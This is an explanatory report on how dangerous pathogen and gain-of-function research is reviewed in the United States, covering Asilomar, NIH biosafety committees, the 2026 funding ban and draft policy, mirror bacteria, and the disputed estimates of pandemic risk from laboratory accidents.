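# Self-Regulation and Independent Review of Dangerous Pathogen Research

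## Dangerous pathogen research and who decides whether it goes ahead

Dangerous pathogen research is laboratory work on microbes and toxins that could do serious harm if they escaped or someone misused them. Most of it is routine, and vaccines, diagnostic tests and treatments depend on it. The dispute is over a small part of virology, experiments that may produce a virus that spreads more easily among people or makes them sicker than the original did. In the Undark magazine article *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work*, Michael Imperiale, a virologist who has advised the US government on such experiments, estimated that perhaps a dozen laboratories worldwide do the riskiest kind, including a handful in the United States.

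The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, has historically funded American research on dangerous pathogens. Whether an experiment goes ahead has depended mostly on the scientists who propose it, the universities that house it and the agencies that fund it. Critics want somebody without a stake in the research to decide. Many virologists reply that badly designed rules would stop useful work and leave the country less prepared for the next pandemic.

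### Why virologists alter pathogens

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025), a briefing for the US Congress, the main argument for deliberately altering viruses is that scientists who know which changes matter can prepare vaccines and drugs before those changes appear in patients. Viruses mutate naturally. Manufacturers have made influenza vaccines since the 1940s and still have to produce new ones every year because small changes in the virus wear away the protection.

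H5N1 bird flu is the standard example. In the early 2000s, more people began to catch it from poultry, and about 60% of those known to be infected died, compared with one estimate of 1.1% for COVID-19 in the United States. H5N1 did not spread easily from person to person, and it still doesn't. Some virologists wanted to find out whether it could start to do so, and which changes would allow it, so that health officials would know what to look for in samples from birds and farms.

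It is uncertain how much such experiments can reveal. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, began to doubt their value while preparing a lecture on a drug-resistant flu that had spread worldwide a few years earlier. Laboratory work had suggested that one of its mutations severely weakened the virus. In nature, the same mutation became an advantage as the strain carrying it evolved. A finding about one strain may be misleading about the next, and flu evolves so quickly that the finding may be out of date by the time it is published.

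Virologists often alter viruses to make them less dangerous, so that they can study them more safely or so that a vaccine can contain a live virus without causing the disease. But an experiment can make a virus more dangerous even if nobody designed it to do so.

### The labels and why people dispute them

Four official terms recur in the debate, and they overlap.

Dual-use research of concern (DURC) is life sciences research whose results someone could misapply to do serious harm "with no, or only minor, modification", in the wording of the *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024). The danger may come from a microbe or from a published paper. Specialists call the second kind an information hazard, meaning a risk that arises from spreading true information.

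Gain-of-function research is a much wider category. Taken literally, it includes any research that gives an organism a new or stronger ability, such as engineering bacteria to make insulin. Journalists and politicians usually mean something narrower. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, a report from a news service at the University of Minnesota, uses the phrase for infectious agents or toxins that scientists have altered to cause more disease, spread better or infect new hosts. Even this narrower definition includes much work that nobody worries about.

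Concern centers on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens, which can spread widely and cause serious disease in people, and which someone has made more transmissible or more virulent in a laboratory. Officials have renamed this category more than once. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* lists "gain-of-function research of concern" and "pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential" among the variants. The newest term is dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research, which is defined by both an experiment's outcome and its possible harm to society. This has been the category barred from US federal funding since July 2026.

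Some cases are easy to classify. Vaccine makers adapt flu strains to grow well in hens' eggs. These strains have literally gained a function, but they are less dangerous to people than their wild relatives. The experiments made public in 2011, which adapted H5N1 to spread between mammals, were clearly more dangerous, and the argument over them brought the phrase "gain of function" into politics.

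Researchers can run into trouble even over weakened viruses, however. In 2017 Seema Lakdawala, then at the University of Pittsburgh, received a shipment of greatly weakened bird flu viruses. She told Undark that the university's biosafety officers insisted the viruses fell under federal security rules and brought the police to confiscate them. By her account, the FBI called, she hired a lawyer, and the university eventually conceded that the viruses were not dangerous. The university said it had followed all the appropriate protocols and consulted federal regulators.

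The hard cases lie between these, and they tend to depend on which virus the altered one is compared with. In 2021 a team whose leader spoke to Undark anonymously wanted to know how certain naturally occurring mutations affected the virus that causes COVID-19. The team used a slightly weakened version of the original strain for safety. The mutations made this version grow better and cause more disease in animals, but it still did not grow as well as the original. The virus was therefore enhanced relative to its laboratory parent but not relative to the strain that had already spread around the world. NIH decided that the proposed follow-up work needed the special federal review, known as P3CO, then in force for enhanced potential pandemic pathogens. The team disagreed. Imperiale, shown a description of the proposal, said he would need to know more before he could say whether it met the threshold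 for that review.

A similar but better-known dispute concerns research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Under a 2014 NIH grant, researchers there produced modified bat coronaviruses that could infect human cells. Some critics say the government's pause on gain-of-function funding, which began that year, should have covered the work. Others point out that the unmodified virus could also infect human cells, so the experiment had not enhanced it. NIH reportedly agreed with the second view.

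No wording seems likely to remove the difficulty. The 2024 rules were meant to exclude ordinary work. For example, guidance that Texas Tech University gave its researchers normally excludes tests of antiviral drugs against circulating viruses, unless the tests could reasonably be expected to produce a drug-resistant strain with enhanced pandemic potential. But someone has to predict what the tests might produce. As the Congressional Research Service notes, a broad definition covers harmless research, a narrow one may have little effect, and people can interpret either in a way that lets their own work continue. A great deal therefore depends on who decides whether a project meets the definition.

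### Biosafety, biosecurity and the rules for laboratories

Biosafety is the prevention of accidental exposure and release, such as when a technician pricks a finger with a contaminated needle. Biosecurity is the prevention of theft, misuse and deliberate release, so a vial missing from a locked freezer is a biosecurity problem. An experiment with excellent biosafety can still be a biosecurity risk if its published results would help an attacker.

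Laboratories contain microbes at one of four biosafety levels, each of which adds precautions to the one before. At level 1, staff work on open benches with organisms not known to make healthy adults ill. Level 2 is for moderate hazards. Entry is restricted during the work, and staff use a cabinet or similar enclosure for any procedure that might splash or create a fine spray. Level 3 laboratories have special engineering for agents that can cause serious or fatal disease when inhaled. Level 4 is for agents such as exotic viruses that are often fatal and have no vaccine or treatment. In 2020, the federal register of laboratories holding the most dangerous agents listed 190 organisations with level 3 laboratories and eight with level 4.

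The institution chooses the biosafety level in consultation with the researcher, using a manual that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and NIH publish. The manual is advisory, although some funders make compliance a condition of a grant. The biosafety level describes the precautions, while a separate scale of four risk groups ranks microbes by the harm they do to people. A microbe's risk group need not match the biosafety level, because a modified microbe may be more or less dangerous than its parent and some procedures are riskier than others.

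Select agents are microbes and toxins on a federal list of those that could severely threaten people, animals or plants, including those that cause anthrax and smallpox. Congress ordered the first list in 1996, after a microbiologist bought three vials of plague bacteria under false pretences, and tightened the law after the anthrax attacks of 2001 killed five people. The list held 63 entries at the end of 2025, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Working to Keep Laboratories Safe and Secure* (2025). Any organisation that keeps a listed agent must register, and the FBI vets each person who handles one. In 2024, 230 organisations were registered. Inspectors made 196 visits that year, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *2024 Annual Report* (2025). When they find serious problems, the programme can suspend or revoke a registration. It can also refer a case to federal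 investigators, which may lead to fines, or notify the FBI, which may lead to criminal penalties.

The list does not match pandemic potential very closely. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ*, the virus that causes COVID-19 is not on it, though certain laboratory hybrids of that virus are.

### Who can stop a proposal

If a virologist at an American university wants NIH funding to study how an animal flu virus might start spreading between people, five parties can stop the project.

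Virologists are the first to assess their own research. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, issued in July 2026, requires grant applicants to decide whether their proposal is, or might be, dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research and to sign an attestation of their answer. Applicants who think it might be must weigh the risks and benefits with their university before applying. If funded work may have turned into DGOF research, the virologist, who would be the first to notice, must halt it immediately and notify the university and the funder within 24 hours.

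Two university committees review the proposal. The institutional biosafety committee (IBC) examines containment, facilities and training to decide whether the laboratory can do the work safely, and it can withhold approval. NIH currently requires these committees to review work with recombinant or synthetic genetic material, and many universities have them review other hazards as well. In August 2026, NIH proposed in its *Request for Comment* (2026) to extend the requirement to biological hazards in general. Under that draft, a committee would need at least five members, two of them from outside the institution to represent the surrounding community, and members could not vote on their own projects. The second committee, which the July policy calls an institutional review entity, considers the broader effects the research could have on society. It also has at least five members. Universities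 must keep people with conflicts of interest off its reviews, and the policy encourages but does not require them to appoint someone from the local community.

The funder reviews the proposal next. A panel of scientists judges whether it is worth paying for, and agency officials check the virologist's attestation against it. If the officials think the project might be DGOF research, it goes to a single government panel, the independent third-party review body (ITPRB), which should make a recommendation within 90 days where practicable. The agency then decides, but it may not fund anything that meets the DGOF definition. In July 2026, NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) left projects that officials had already flagged on hold until the agency had written its detailed requirements. A refusal at this stage withholds federal money but does not make the experiment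 illegal, so a private sponsor could still pay for it.

A regulator can make dangerous pathogen research illegal, but only in a small set of cases. If the virus is a select agent, the university needs a registration and the virologist needs clearance, regardless of who funds the work. For a short list of experiments, federal law also requires the health secretary's approval in advance. eCFR's *Restricted experiments* (2026) allows the secretary to revoke that approval if the laboratory breaks the rules. This is the strongest veto at any stage of the decision, but it doesn't apply to most proposals.

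Journal editors are the last to review the work. They can reject the paper or ask its authors to leave things out, but by then the virologist has done the experiment and stored any virus it produced. The July policy suggests that editors consider a stricter review for manuscripts of this kind, but doesn't require them to do anything.

### The argument for independent review

Most of the people in this chain do the research, host it, pay for it or publish it. Where such people set the rules, or apply them to their own work, the arrangement is self-regulation. Independent review means review by a body that does not do, host, fund or promote the research it judges. Some scholars whom the Congressional Research Service quotes want risk assessment "directed by those without a clear personal stake in the outcome", and compare this to the ordinary rule for peer review. Spelled out, the case for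 taking the decision away from the present reviewers rests on five premises:

1. Some experiments can harm people far outside the laboratory.
2. Those who decide on them have reasons to judge them too favourably.
3. Their past reviews have failed in ways that matter.
4. Outsiders cannot see enough to correct them.
5. An independent reviewer would do better at an acceptable cost.

Each premise can be doubted separately, and each needs different evidence. The first depends on probabilities and death tolls. The second concerns incentives, and someone could accept it and still reject the third, since people with a stake in a decision often decide well. Past failures could equally have come from vague rules or too little time, and a new reviewer working under the same rules might repeat them. The fourth matters because making the reviews public would be simpler than creating a new authority, and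 might allow journalists, legislators and rival scientists to catch the mistakes themselves. Even someone who accepts the first four may reject the fifth, because a body with no stake in the research may also know less about it, and may refuse experiments that would have saved lives.

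## What self-regulation means and the case for it

Self-regulation can mean at least four different arrangements, though people on both sides of the dispute talk about it as if it were one. The penalties range from a colleague's disapproval to the loss of a university's federal funding.

| Form | Who writes the rule | Who applies it | What can happen to someone who breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional norms | Scientists in the field, through letters, meetings and custom | Each researcher | Colleagues may object or stop cooperating |
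| Institutional review | Mostly NIH, with additions by the university | A committee that the university appoints | The university can stop the project, and NIH can withhold grants |
| Funder review | The agency or the White House | The agency's staff and advisers | The agency can refuse or withdraw its money |
| Journal screening | Publishers and editors | Editors and the experts they consult | The journal can reject the paper |

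Norms are the weakest of these, partly because senior scientists can pressure junior ones to set them aside. In 1971 Andrew Lewis, a young virologist at NIH, was studying hybrid viruses that he thought might be hazardous. James Watson, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, wanted samples for the laboratory he directed, but Lewis wanted recipients to acknowledge the hazards and agree to precautions first. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, recounts that Watson approached Lewis at a meeting and listed the ways he could force Lewis to share the viruses. Lewis sent the samples the next month, and NIH adopted the precautions he had asked for only later.

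Journals have a more formal procedure. *Virology under the Microscope* (Goodrum, Lowen and colleagues, 2023) describes the one used at the American Society for Microbiology's journals. Several people can flag a worrying manuscript when it arrives, and the editor in chief then discusses it with specialists.

University committees are a mixed case because they apply a rule somebody else wrote, the NIH Guidelines, which cover research with recombinant or synthetic genetic material. Wolinetz (2024), who had run science policy at NIH, told the Senate in *Oversight of U.S. Taxpayer Funded High-Risk Virus Research* that NIH has no legal power to enforce the Guidelines as regulations. They still bind universities because NIH makes compliance a condition of its grants, and few universities would risk losing those. They also cover privately funded experiments at any institution that receives NIH money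 for such research, although Wolinetz thought it unclear what NIH could do about a violation beyond its own funding.

### Asilomar and the NIH Guidelines

This arrangement began in the early 1970s, when biologists were learning to join DNA from different species, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus into a common gut bacterium. The virus caused tumors in hamsters. In June 1971 Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, telephoned him to object. Berg consulted other colleagues and then postponed that part of the work.

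Two years later, scientists at a conference on nucleic acids voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences for advice, and the Academy turned to Berg. In July 1974 he and a small group of colleagues asked scientists everywhere to voluntarily hold off on two kinds of experiment. One kind might have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other involved DNA from animal viruses. Time's *Doomsday* compared the appeal to physicists' 1939 request that their colleagues stop publishing atomic data that Germany might use.

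The pause was meant to last until an international meeting, which Berg's group held in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference center on the California coast. Berg chose about 150 molecular biologists to attend, some 60 of them from outside the United States. Sixteen reporters could attend if they filed no stories until the meeting ended. David Baltimore, one of the organizers, warned the participants that if they failed to agree, there was no one else to turn to. On the third evening a panel of lawyers explained legal liability to them, and one suggested that the secretary of labor might end up with the final say over their experiments. According to Fredrickson, this made the scientists more determined to settle the matter themselves.

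The next morning they voted to resume work under safeguards, with some experiments still off limits. Four or five people voted against the final statement, including Stanley Cohen, a pioneer of the technique, who objected that he could not support something without seeing the wording. A day later a new NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. The NIH Guidelines followed in 1976 and created the institutional biosafety committees.

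Critics complained that scientists were making public policy in private, and they had good grounds, given the guest list and the press embargo. Science for the People, an activist group, had sent the conference an open letter demanding public participation. The signers, some of them molecular biologists, did not believe the field was "capable of wisely regulating this development alone". Conference participants never formally discussed the letter.

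Politicians then came close to taking over regulation of the research. In 1977 New York's legislature passed a restrictive bill, which the governor vetoed after biologists lobbied him. Senator Edward Kennedy sponsored a national commission for biology, like those that regulated atomic energy. The proposal failed in a House committee, partly because two of the chairmen disliked each other, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015). Some of the scientists regretted having raised the alarm. Watson, who had signed the 1974 appeal, called the moratorium "a silly emotional response", according to Distillations, a history of science magazine.

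Asilomar is the usual example of scientists governing themselves well, and in some ways it deserves to be. The scientists stopped before anyone was harmed, and the limits they accepted proved stricter than necessary. A 1977 meeting concluded that the standard laboratory strain of the gut bacterium E. coli was very unlikely to become a dangerous pathogen, and NIH substantially relaxed the rules from the end of 1978. But Wolinetz points out that the scientists were under heavy pressure to create some oversight or face prohibition, so the episode is weak evidence of what they would have done if left alone. And because the hazard proved small, nobody found out whether they would have given up work that was both valuable to them and dangerous.

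### How a biosafety committee works today

The current Guidelines already require an institutional biosafety committee (IBC) to include members of the local community. The full committee must review projects, and no member may approve one on its behalf. The committee needs NIH's permission to lower the containment level for any project. The institution must report significant accidents and violations to NIH within 30 days, and some exposures immediately. Since June 2025, the institution has also had to post the committee's minutes online.

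Wolinetz told the Senate that institutions choose whether their committees review hazards outside the Guidelines. How well the committees can do this work depends on how much their institutions will spend.

Institutions pay for nearly all of their own biosafety oversight. Gillum and Vogel (2022) explained in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that researchers could not charge biosafety staff to their federal grants, so universities had to find the money elsewhere. The jobs were often badly paid and turnover was high. There was no standard definition of a biosafety officer or standard procedure for internal review, so each institution interpreted federal policy for itself.

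Gillum and Vogel's example was an experiment at Boston University. To learn why the omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus was relatively mild, researchers there made a hybrid of omicron and an older strain. The hybrid killed 80% of the infected mice, while omicron killed none and the older strain killed all of them. The university's reviewers and the city's health officials had approved the work. The university had not raised it with the federal institute that funded some of the team's research, because it judged that the institute had not paid for this experiment directly and that the hybrid was not more dangerous than the older strain. When the results appeared in 2022, newspapers reported a more lethal COVID strain and the institute promised a review. The university may well have been right about the virus, but it had decided on its own that it did not need to consult the institute.

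### What NIH proposed in August 2026

NIH's draft biosafety policy would replace the Guidelines. It would cover biological hazards in general, including unmodified human pathogens, but would no longer cover genetically modified plants. It would apply to all biomedical research with these hazards at any institution that receives NIH funding, whoever pays for the experiment.

Review would depend more on risk under the draft. At present, NIH must agree to every reduction in containment. NIH says the draft would let a committee lower containment by itself for moderate-risk microbes, and let a single member approve some routine work, such as experiments with well-characterized cell lines. NIH would still decide the first request to lower containment for the two most dangerous risk groups. It would also have to approve work on new or emerging agents that have no recommended containment level. Committee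 approvals would expire after three years at most.

Institutions would need a written assurance, approved by NIH and valid for up to four years, before they could do any of this research. NIH could restrict or withdraw the assurance. Any institution with a level 3 or 4 laboratory would have to appoint a biosafety officer with a vote on the committee. Institutions would have to report serious incidents to NIH within 24 hours and submit a full report within 30 days. The draft also provides for a national center to collect confidential reports of near misses. NIH could not use those reports to punish anyone unless the incident had caused an infection or a release into the environment.

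These changes are substantial, but the committee would still belong to the institution whose research it reviews, and NIH would still make the rules and be the largest funder. The people NIH consulted disagreed about what to do next. Some microbiologists wanted to replace NIH approval of certain experiments with more power for local biosafety officers, according to NIH's *ASM 2nd Meeting Summary* (2026). Biosafety Now, a group that campaigns for stricter controls on pathogen research, wanted universal, legally binding rules, according to NIH's *Biosafety Now Summary* (2026). Campus safety staff asked for a share of grant money to pay for biosafety, according to NIH's *CSHEMA Summary* (2026).

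Comments on the draft policy closed on October 19, 2026. The timetable in NIH's *Biosafety Modernization Initiative* (2026) called for a final policy in the fall, but NIH does not appear to have published one by early December. The policy would take effect six months after publication, so the old Guidelines will probably still apply well into 2027.

### Why scientists might be the right people to decide

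Goodrum and colleagues, 156 virologists in all, published their defense of the existing system in January 2023, as a new Congress was considering hearings on their field. They accept that some experiments carry risks greater than their benefits and that somebody must be able to prevent them, but they argue that the necessary layers of review already exist and need to be applied consistently. In their view, Congress should supervise, but "such decisions should not be legislated". They add that very few virology experiments could enhance a pandemic pathogen, so clumsy rules would mostly slow down work on vaccines and drugs.

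Bahry (2023), in *Rational Discourse on Virology and Pandemics*, replied that the riskiest experiments have fewer benefits than the virologists imply. This matters even to someone who trusts the virologists' judgment of the risks, because a reviewer who overrates the benefits will approve too many experiments.

The obvious reason to leave decisions with scientists is their expertise. Reviewers have to predict what a change will do to a virus, and few people outside the field can even try. Local reviewers also know things a national panel would have to take on trust, such as whether the ventilation is reliable and whether the person running the experiment is careful. But virologists say that prediction has limits. Felicia Goodrum, then president of the American Society for Virology, told a public meeting that "it is not possible to absolutely predict the biology of a virus". She was arguing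 against sorting research into risky and safe, according to *Virologists push back on more regulation of viruses made more lethal*, a report by U.S. Right to Know, an advocacy group critical of such experiments. If she is right, an expert's assurance that an experiment will be harmless is also less reliable.

The expertise also has to be the right kind. At Asilomar, Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with epidemics, asked the members of one panel to raise their hands if they had experience handling organisms that cause epidemics. The members, leading molecular biologists who were drawing up safety rules, admitted rather sheepishly that they probably had too little. Giving a biosafety officer a vote is a sensible answer to that problem, and it leaves the decision with the institution.

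The argument from speed seems stronger. A field that can invent a new kind of experiment in a year needs rules that can be changed quickly. NIH put the Asilomar statement into force the day after the scientists agreed on it, while Kennedy's bill never became law. NIH has since amended the Guidelines dozens of times. The select agent list, which does have the force of law, changes through a formal rule-making process, and Wolinetz considers it poorly suited to new threats.

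Another argument for self-regulation concerns safety culture, the habits that make people take care when nobody is checking. A technician who expects punishment may hide a torn glove, which is presumably why NIH wants its near-miss reports to be confidential. Outside rules can also encourage people to do the minimum. Federal policy on dual-use research once covered only 15 listed agents, and Wolinetz saw a risk that anyone working on something else could tick a box and ignore it. Some institutions reviewed risky work beyond the list anyway, which is probably the best evidence that the culture exists. Yet she also credits the flawed policy with making researchers and institutions notice misuse risks they had overlooked despite decades of debate, so the policy seems to have helped create that culture.

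Finally, laboratory staff are usually the first people infected in an accident. NIH dedicated one of its buildings to scientists who had caught fatal diseases through their work. Staff have more at stake than any outside inspector, so they have a strong reason to insist on working equipment and sensible procedures.

Researchers' interest in protecting themselves is a good reason to trust them with ordinary biosafety, though not a complete one. Fredrickson describes virologists of the 1950s and 1960s working with viruses on open tables and drawing up cultures by mouth through a pipette plugged with cotton. They did this despite the risk to their own health, because everyone did. Self-protection is also a weaker safeguard when the danger is mostly to other people. A young researcher might reasonably accept a small chance of a week in bed with an infection that could kill an elderly neighbor.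 Publishing a method that helps an attacker may not endanger the researcher at all.

### Mirror life

The clearest recent case of scientists restraining themselves concerns mirror bacteria, which nobody has made. Many biological molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, and living things consistently use one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal Science that immune systems might fail to recognize such a bacterium and that natural predators might not keep it in check. It could then cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants across much of the world. They thought scientists were at least a decade away from being able to make one.

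A group of scientists asked other researchers not to make mirror bacteria, and funders not to pay for the attempt, unless compelling evidence emerged that the bacteria would be safe. Some members had been working toward mirror bacteria themselves, including Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, who gave up her project to build a mirror cell. The US funding ban of July 2026 covers mirror organisms.

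The mirror life warning went further than Asilomar. The biologists of 1974 paused their work for some months and met to work out how to resume it, while the scientists who warned about mirror life were prepared to accept that it might never be created. It is fair to count this in favor of self-regulation, since only specialists could see the danger, and they spoke up long before any government asked them to.

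But restraint required much less sacrifice here than it does in virology. No mirror bacteria existed, and no large field depended on making them for its grants and careers. The most plausible medical benefit, drugs made of mirror molecules that the body breaks down slowly, doesn't require a living organism, and the scientists who called for restraint wanted that research to continue. The research to avoid was also easy to define, since a complete mirror bacterium is unlike anything in nature. A virologist who alters a flu virus is doing something much closer to the ordinary work of an established field, and can argue that stopping would leave people less prepared for a pandemic that might come anyway.

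The scientists who gave up work on mirror life also asked funders not to fund it, so that a colleague who disagreed with them would find it harder to go ahead.

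## How likely and how large the harm could be

The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria broadly agreed on how bad the result could be, but there is no such agreement about altered flu viruses. Two estimates published six weeks apart in the same journal differ by a factor of about 40 million on the chance that one laboratory would start an epidemic in a given year.

### The calculation by Lipsitch and Inglesby

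The higher estimate comes from Lipsitch and Inglesby's *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014), which defends the government's new pause on funding for such work. Because there were no past pandemics from enhanced flu viruses to count, they multiplied three quantities: how often laboratory workers become infected, how likely one infection would be to start uncontrolled spread, and how many people the resulting pandemic would kill.

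The infection estimate is based on reports from American laboratories that hold select agents. Level 3 laboratories reported four infections over 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% per laboratory-year. A laboratory-year is one laboratory operating for one year.

A computer simulation gave a 10% to 20% chance that a virus would escape control after infecting a laboratory worker, and simpler models gave anything from 5% to 60%. Multiplying the 0.2% yearly chance of such an infection in one laboratory by 5% gives 0.01%, and multiplying it by 60% gives 0.12%, or about 0.1%. By this estimate, one laboratory would have between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic each year.

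Past flu pandemics infected 24% to 38% of the world's population. Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed that the virus would kill between 1% of the people it infected, if greatly weakened, and 60%, roughly the death rate among known human cases of H5N1. For the 2014 world population of about 7 billion, these rates imply about 17 million to 1.6 billion deaths. Their article gives 2 million to 1.4 billion, but the lower figure looks like a mistake because it is too small to produce the article's final result.

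That result is 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year. An expected death toll is an average over a year's possible outcomes. Even on the higher estimate, about 999 years in 1,000 would pass without a pandemic, but a pandemic in the remaining year could kill more than a billion people.

A second set of records suggested a higher risk. Staff in the level 3 laboratories of the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, part of NIH, had three accidental infections in 634,500 hours of work between 1982 and 2003, or about one for every 100 years of full-time work. Lipsitch and Inglesby used that rate to estimate 10,000 to more than 10 million expected deaths per full-time worker per year.

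They noted that their figures could be too high, because most laboratories doing this work take more precautions than an ordinary level 3 laboratory, and a virus that spreads between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in flu research, may not spread between people. The figures could also be too low. The 2,044 laboratory-years included level 2 and level 4 laboratories, because separate figures were not public, so the infection rate at level 3 was probably higher than 0.2%. Klotz (2019), who is at the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation and has criticized the research, similarly calculated 109 or 8,700 deaths per laboratory-year, depending on the fatality rate.

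Natural flu pandemics have occurred about every 30 years, a chance of roughly 3% a year. If a dozen laboratories did the riskiest work all year round, a number in line with Imperiale's guess, then by Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures they would add between 0.1 and 1.2 percentage points to the yearly chance of a pandemic. The top of that range would be a large increase in a risk that the research is meant to reduce.

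### Fouchier's reply

Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam, led one of the H5N1 experiments made public in 2011. In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015), he argued that averages from ordinary laboratories are a poor guide to his own. His staff handle the viruses through gloves fixed to airtight cabinets and work in pairs when handling animals. All are vaccinated against H5N1 and take antiviral drugs after any suspected exposure. He calculated that a worker there would catch the virus and pass it to someone else less than once every 33 billion years.

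He reached that figure by applying one reduction after another to the same accident reports that Lipsitch and Inglesby had used.

| Reason for lowering the risk | Approximate factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Ten people have access to his laboratory, against an average of 34 | 3.5 | Access records |
| None of the reported infections involved a virus | 4 | Treating zero infections as fewer than one |
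| Airtight cabinets, training and work in pairs | 10 | Assumption |
| Vaccination of staff | 3 | Trials of ordinary flu vaccines |
| Antiviral drugs after exposure | 5 | Studies of flu patients and their contacts |
| Vaccinated and treated staff give off less virus | 100 | Assumption drawn from treatment studies |
| Quarantine | 100 | Supposing that contacts fall from about 100 to one |
| The virus spreads less well than pandemic flu | 2 | Assumption |

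The reductions in the chance of infection multiply to a factor of 2,000 and the reductions in the chance of spread to 20,000, which together give the factor of about 40 million. The two factors of 100 matter most, and Fouchier had no measurements from infected laboratory workers to support either.

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, disputed nearly every part of Fouchier's estimate. They argued that the absence of viral infections is weaker evidence than it seems, because by a standard statistical rule, if something has not happened in a given number of trials, its true rate could still be as high as three divided by that number. Here that is about 0.15% per laboratory-year, close to the 0.2% they had started with. They called the factor of 10 arbitrary. They also noted that many workers in the original accident reports already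 had vaccines and prompt treatment, so Fouchier had counted some of that protection twice.

Clinical studies appear to support a five- to eightfold reduction in the chance that treated staff will spread an infection, rather than a 100-fold reduction. Quarantine helps only if somebody notices the exposure, and investigators have found no direct cause for most laboratory infections.

Fouchier's precautions also protect only the people in his laboratory, and several American accidents in 2014 put people elsewhere at risk. CDC staff sent out anthrax bacteria that they wrongly believed they had killed. They shipped a flu sample without knowing that H5N1 had contaminated it, and they exposed a technician to Ebola by confusing live samples with inactivated ones. In each case the material left a high-containment laboratory because somebody thought it was safe. That July, workers moving laboratories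 on the NIH campus found old vials of smallpox virus in a cold store. The anthrax, flu and smallpox incidents caused no known infections, but they happened at two of the institutions that write the country's biosafety manual.

Correcting Fouchier's largest assumptions does not reconcile the two sides. If treated staff are eight times less infectious and quarantine achieves nothing, but everything else in his calculation is right, the accident becomes 1,250 times more likely but would still happen only about once in 26 million years. The worst death toll in Lipsitch and Inglesby's range would then mean about 60 expected deaths per laboratory-year, which the benefits of useful research could plausibly outweigh.

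### What the accident records show

*Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2023) lists 309 infections, eight of them fatal, found by searching journals, databases and news reports. Half were from a single type of salmonella, including 109 in one outbreak among students and clinical laboratory staff across 38 American states. Viruses caused 43 infections, only one of them influenza, so few of these cases resemble an accident with an enhanced virus.

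The same search found 16 escapes, most of which infected nobody. In the worst, a vaccine factory in Lanzhou, China, used expired disinfectant in 2019, and 10,528 people caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease of livestock. No rule about gain-of-function research would have prevented this outbreak.

These totals are minimums, and they can't be used to calculate a rate because nobody knows how many hours of laboratory work produced them. The United States accounts for 238 of the 309 infections, presumably because Americans report more of them. For Canada, Blacksell and colleagues found three infections in 22 years, whereas *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues, 2022) described nine in six years. *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections* (Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, 2025) extended the period to 2024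 and reported 712 infections worldwide. Three extra years can hardly explain the whole increase, so the earlier search must have missed many cases.

American laboratories that hold select agents must report releases, which include any exposure of a worker as well as any escape from a cabinet or similar barrier. They reported 639 releases between 2004 and 2010, according to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* (Merler, Ajelli and colleagues, 2013). Eleven led to infections, none of which was fatal or spread to anyone else. The Federal Select Agent Program received 273 reports in 2024 and says none of the releases led to illness. The higher yearly number could mean more accidents or more diligent reporting. The program knows of no deaths among workers and no illnesses among the public caused by regulated work since the program began in 2003.

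That is a good record, and the strongest evidence for Fouchier's side. But laboratories can report only what they notice, and many high-containment ones do not routinely test their staff's blood for signs of symptomless infections. The record also covers only listed agents in one country.

The record for SARS, the coronavirus disease that spread internationally in 2003, is more worrying. Within nine months, procedural errors at research laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing led to infections. The Singapore and Taiwan accidents each produced one case. The Beijing outbreak, in April 2004, produced 11 cases and 747 exposures. So one of the three accidents led to further spread, though three is too few for a reliable rate. SARS is easier to contain than flu, because people usually pass it on only once they are visibly ill. Any undiagnosed mild infections would raise the number of accidents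 and lower the share that led to further spread.

Under-reporting generally makes laboratory infections look rarer and more likely to spread than they are, because an infection that stops with one technician may go unrecorded while an outbreak attracts investigators. Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues (2026), in *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, counted 70 reported leaks since 1901, 80% of which caused cases in the community. Because the count leaves out unreported infections, it doesn't show that 80% of laboratory infections spread.

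Only one known flu pandemic is suspected to have started with a research accident. In 1977, an H1N1 flu virus appeared in China and the Soviet Union and then spread worldwide, 20 years after H1N1 had disappeared from people. The virus was almost identical to strains from around 1950, so it had probably been in a freezer since then. Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues attribute the pandemic to an accidental release, perhaps of a vaccine strain that its makers had not weakened enough. The disease was mild in young people, and most of the excess deaths were among older people.

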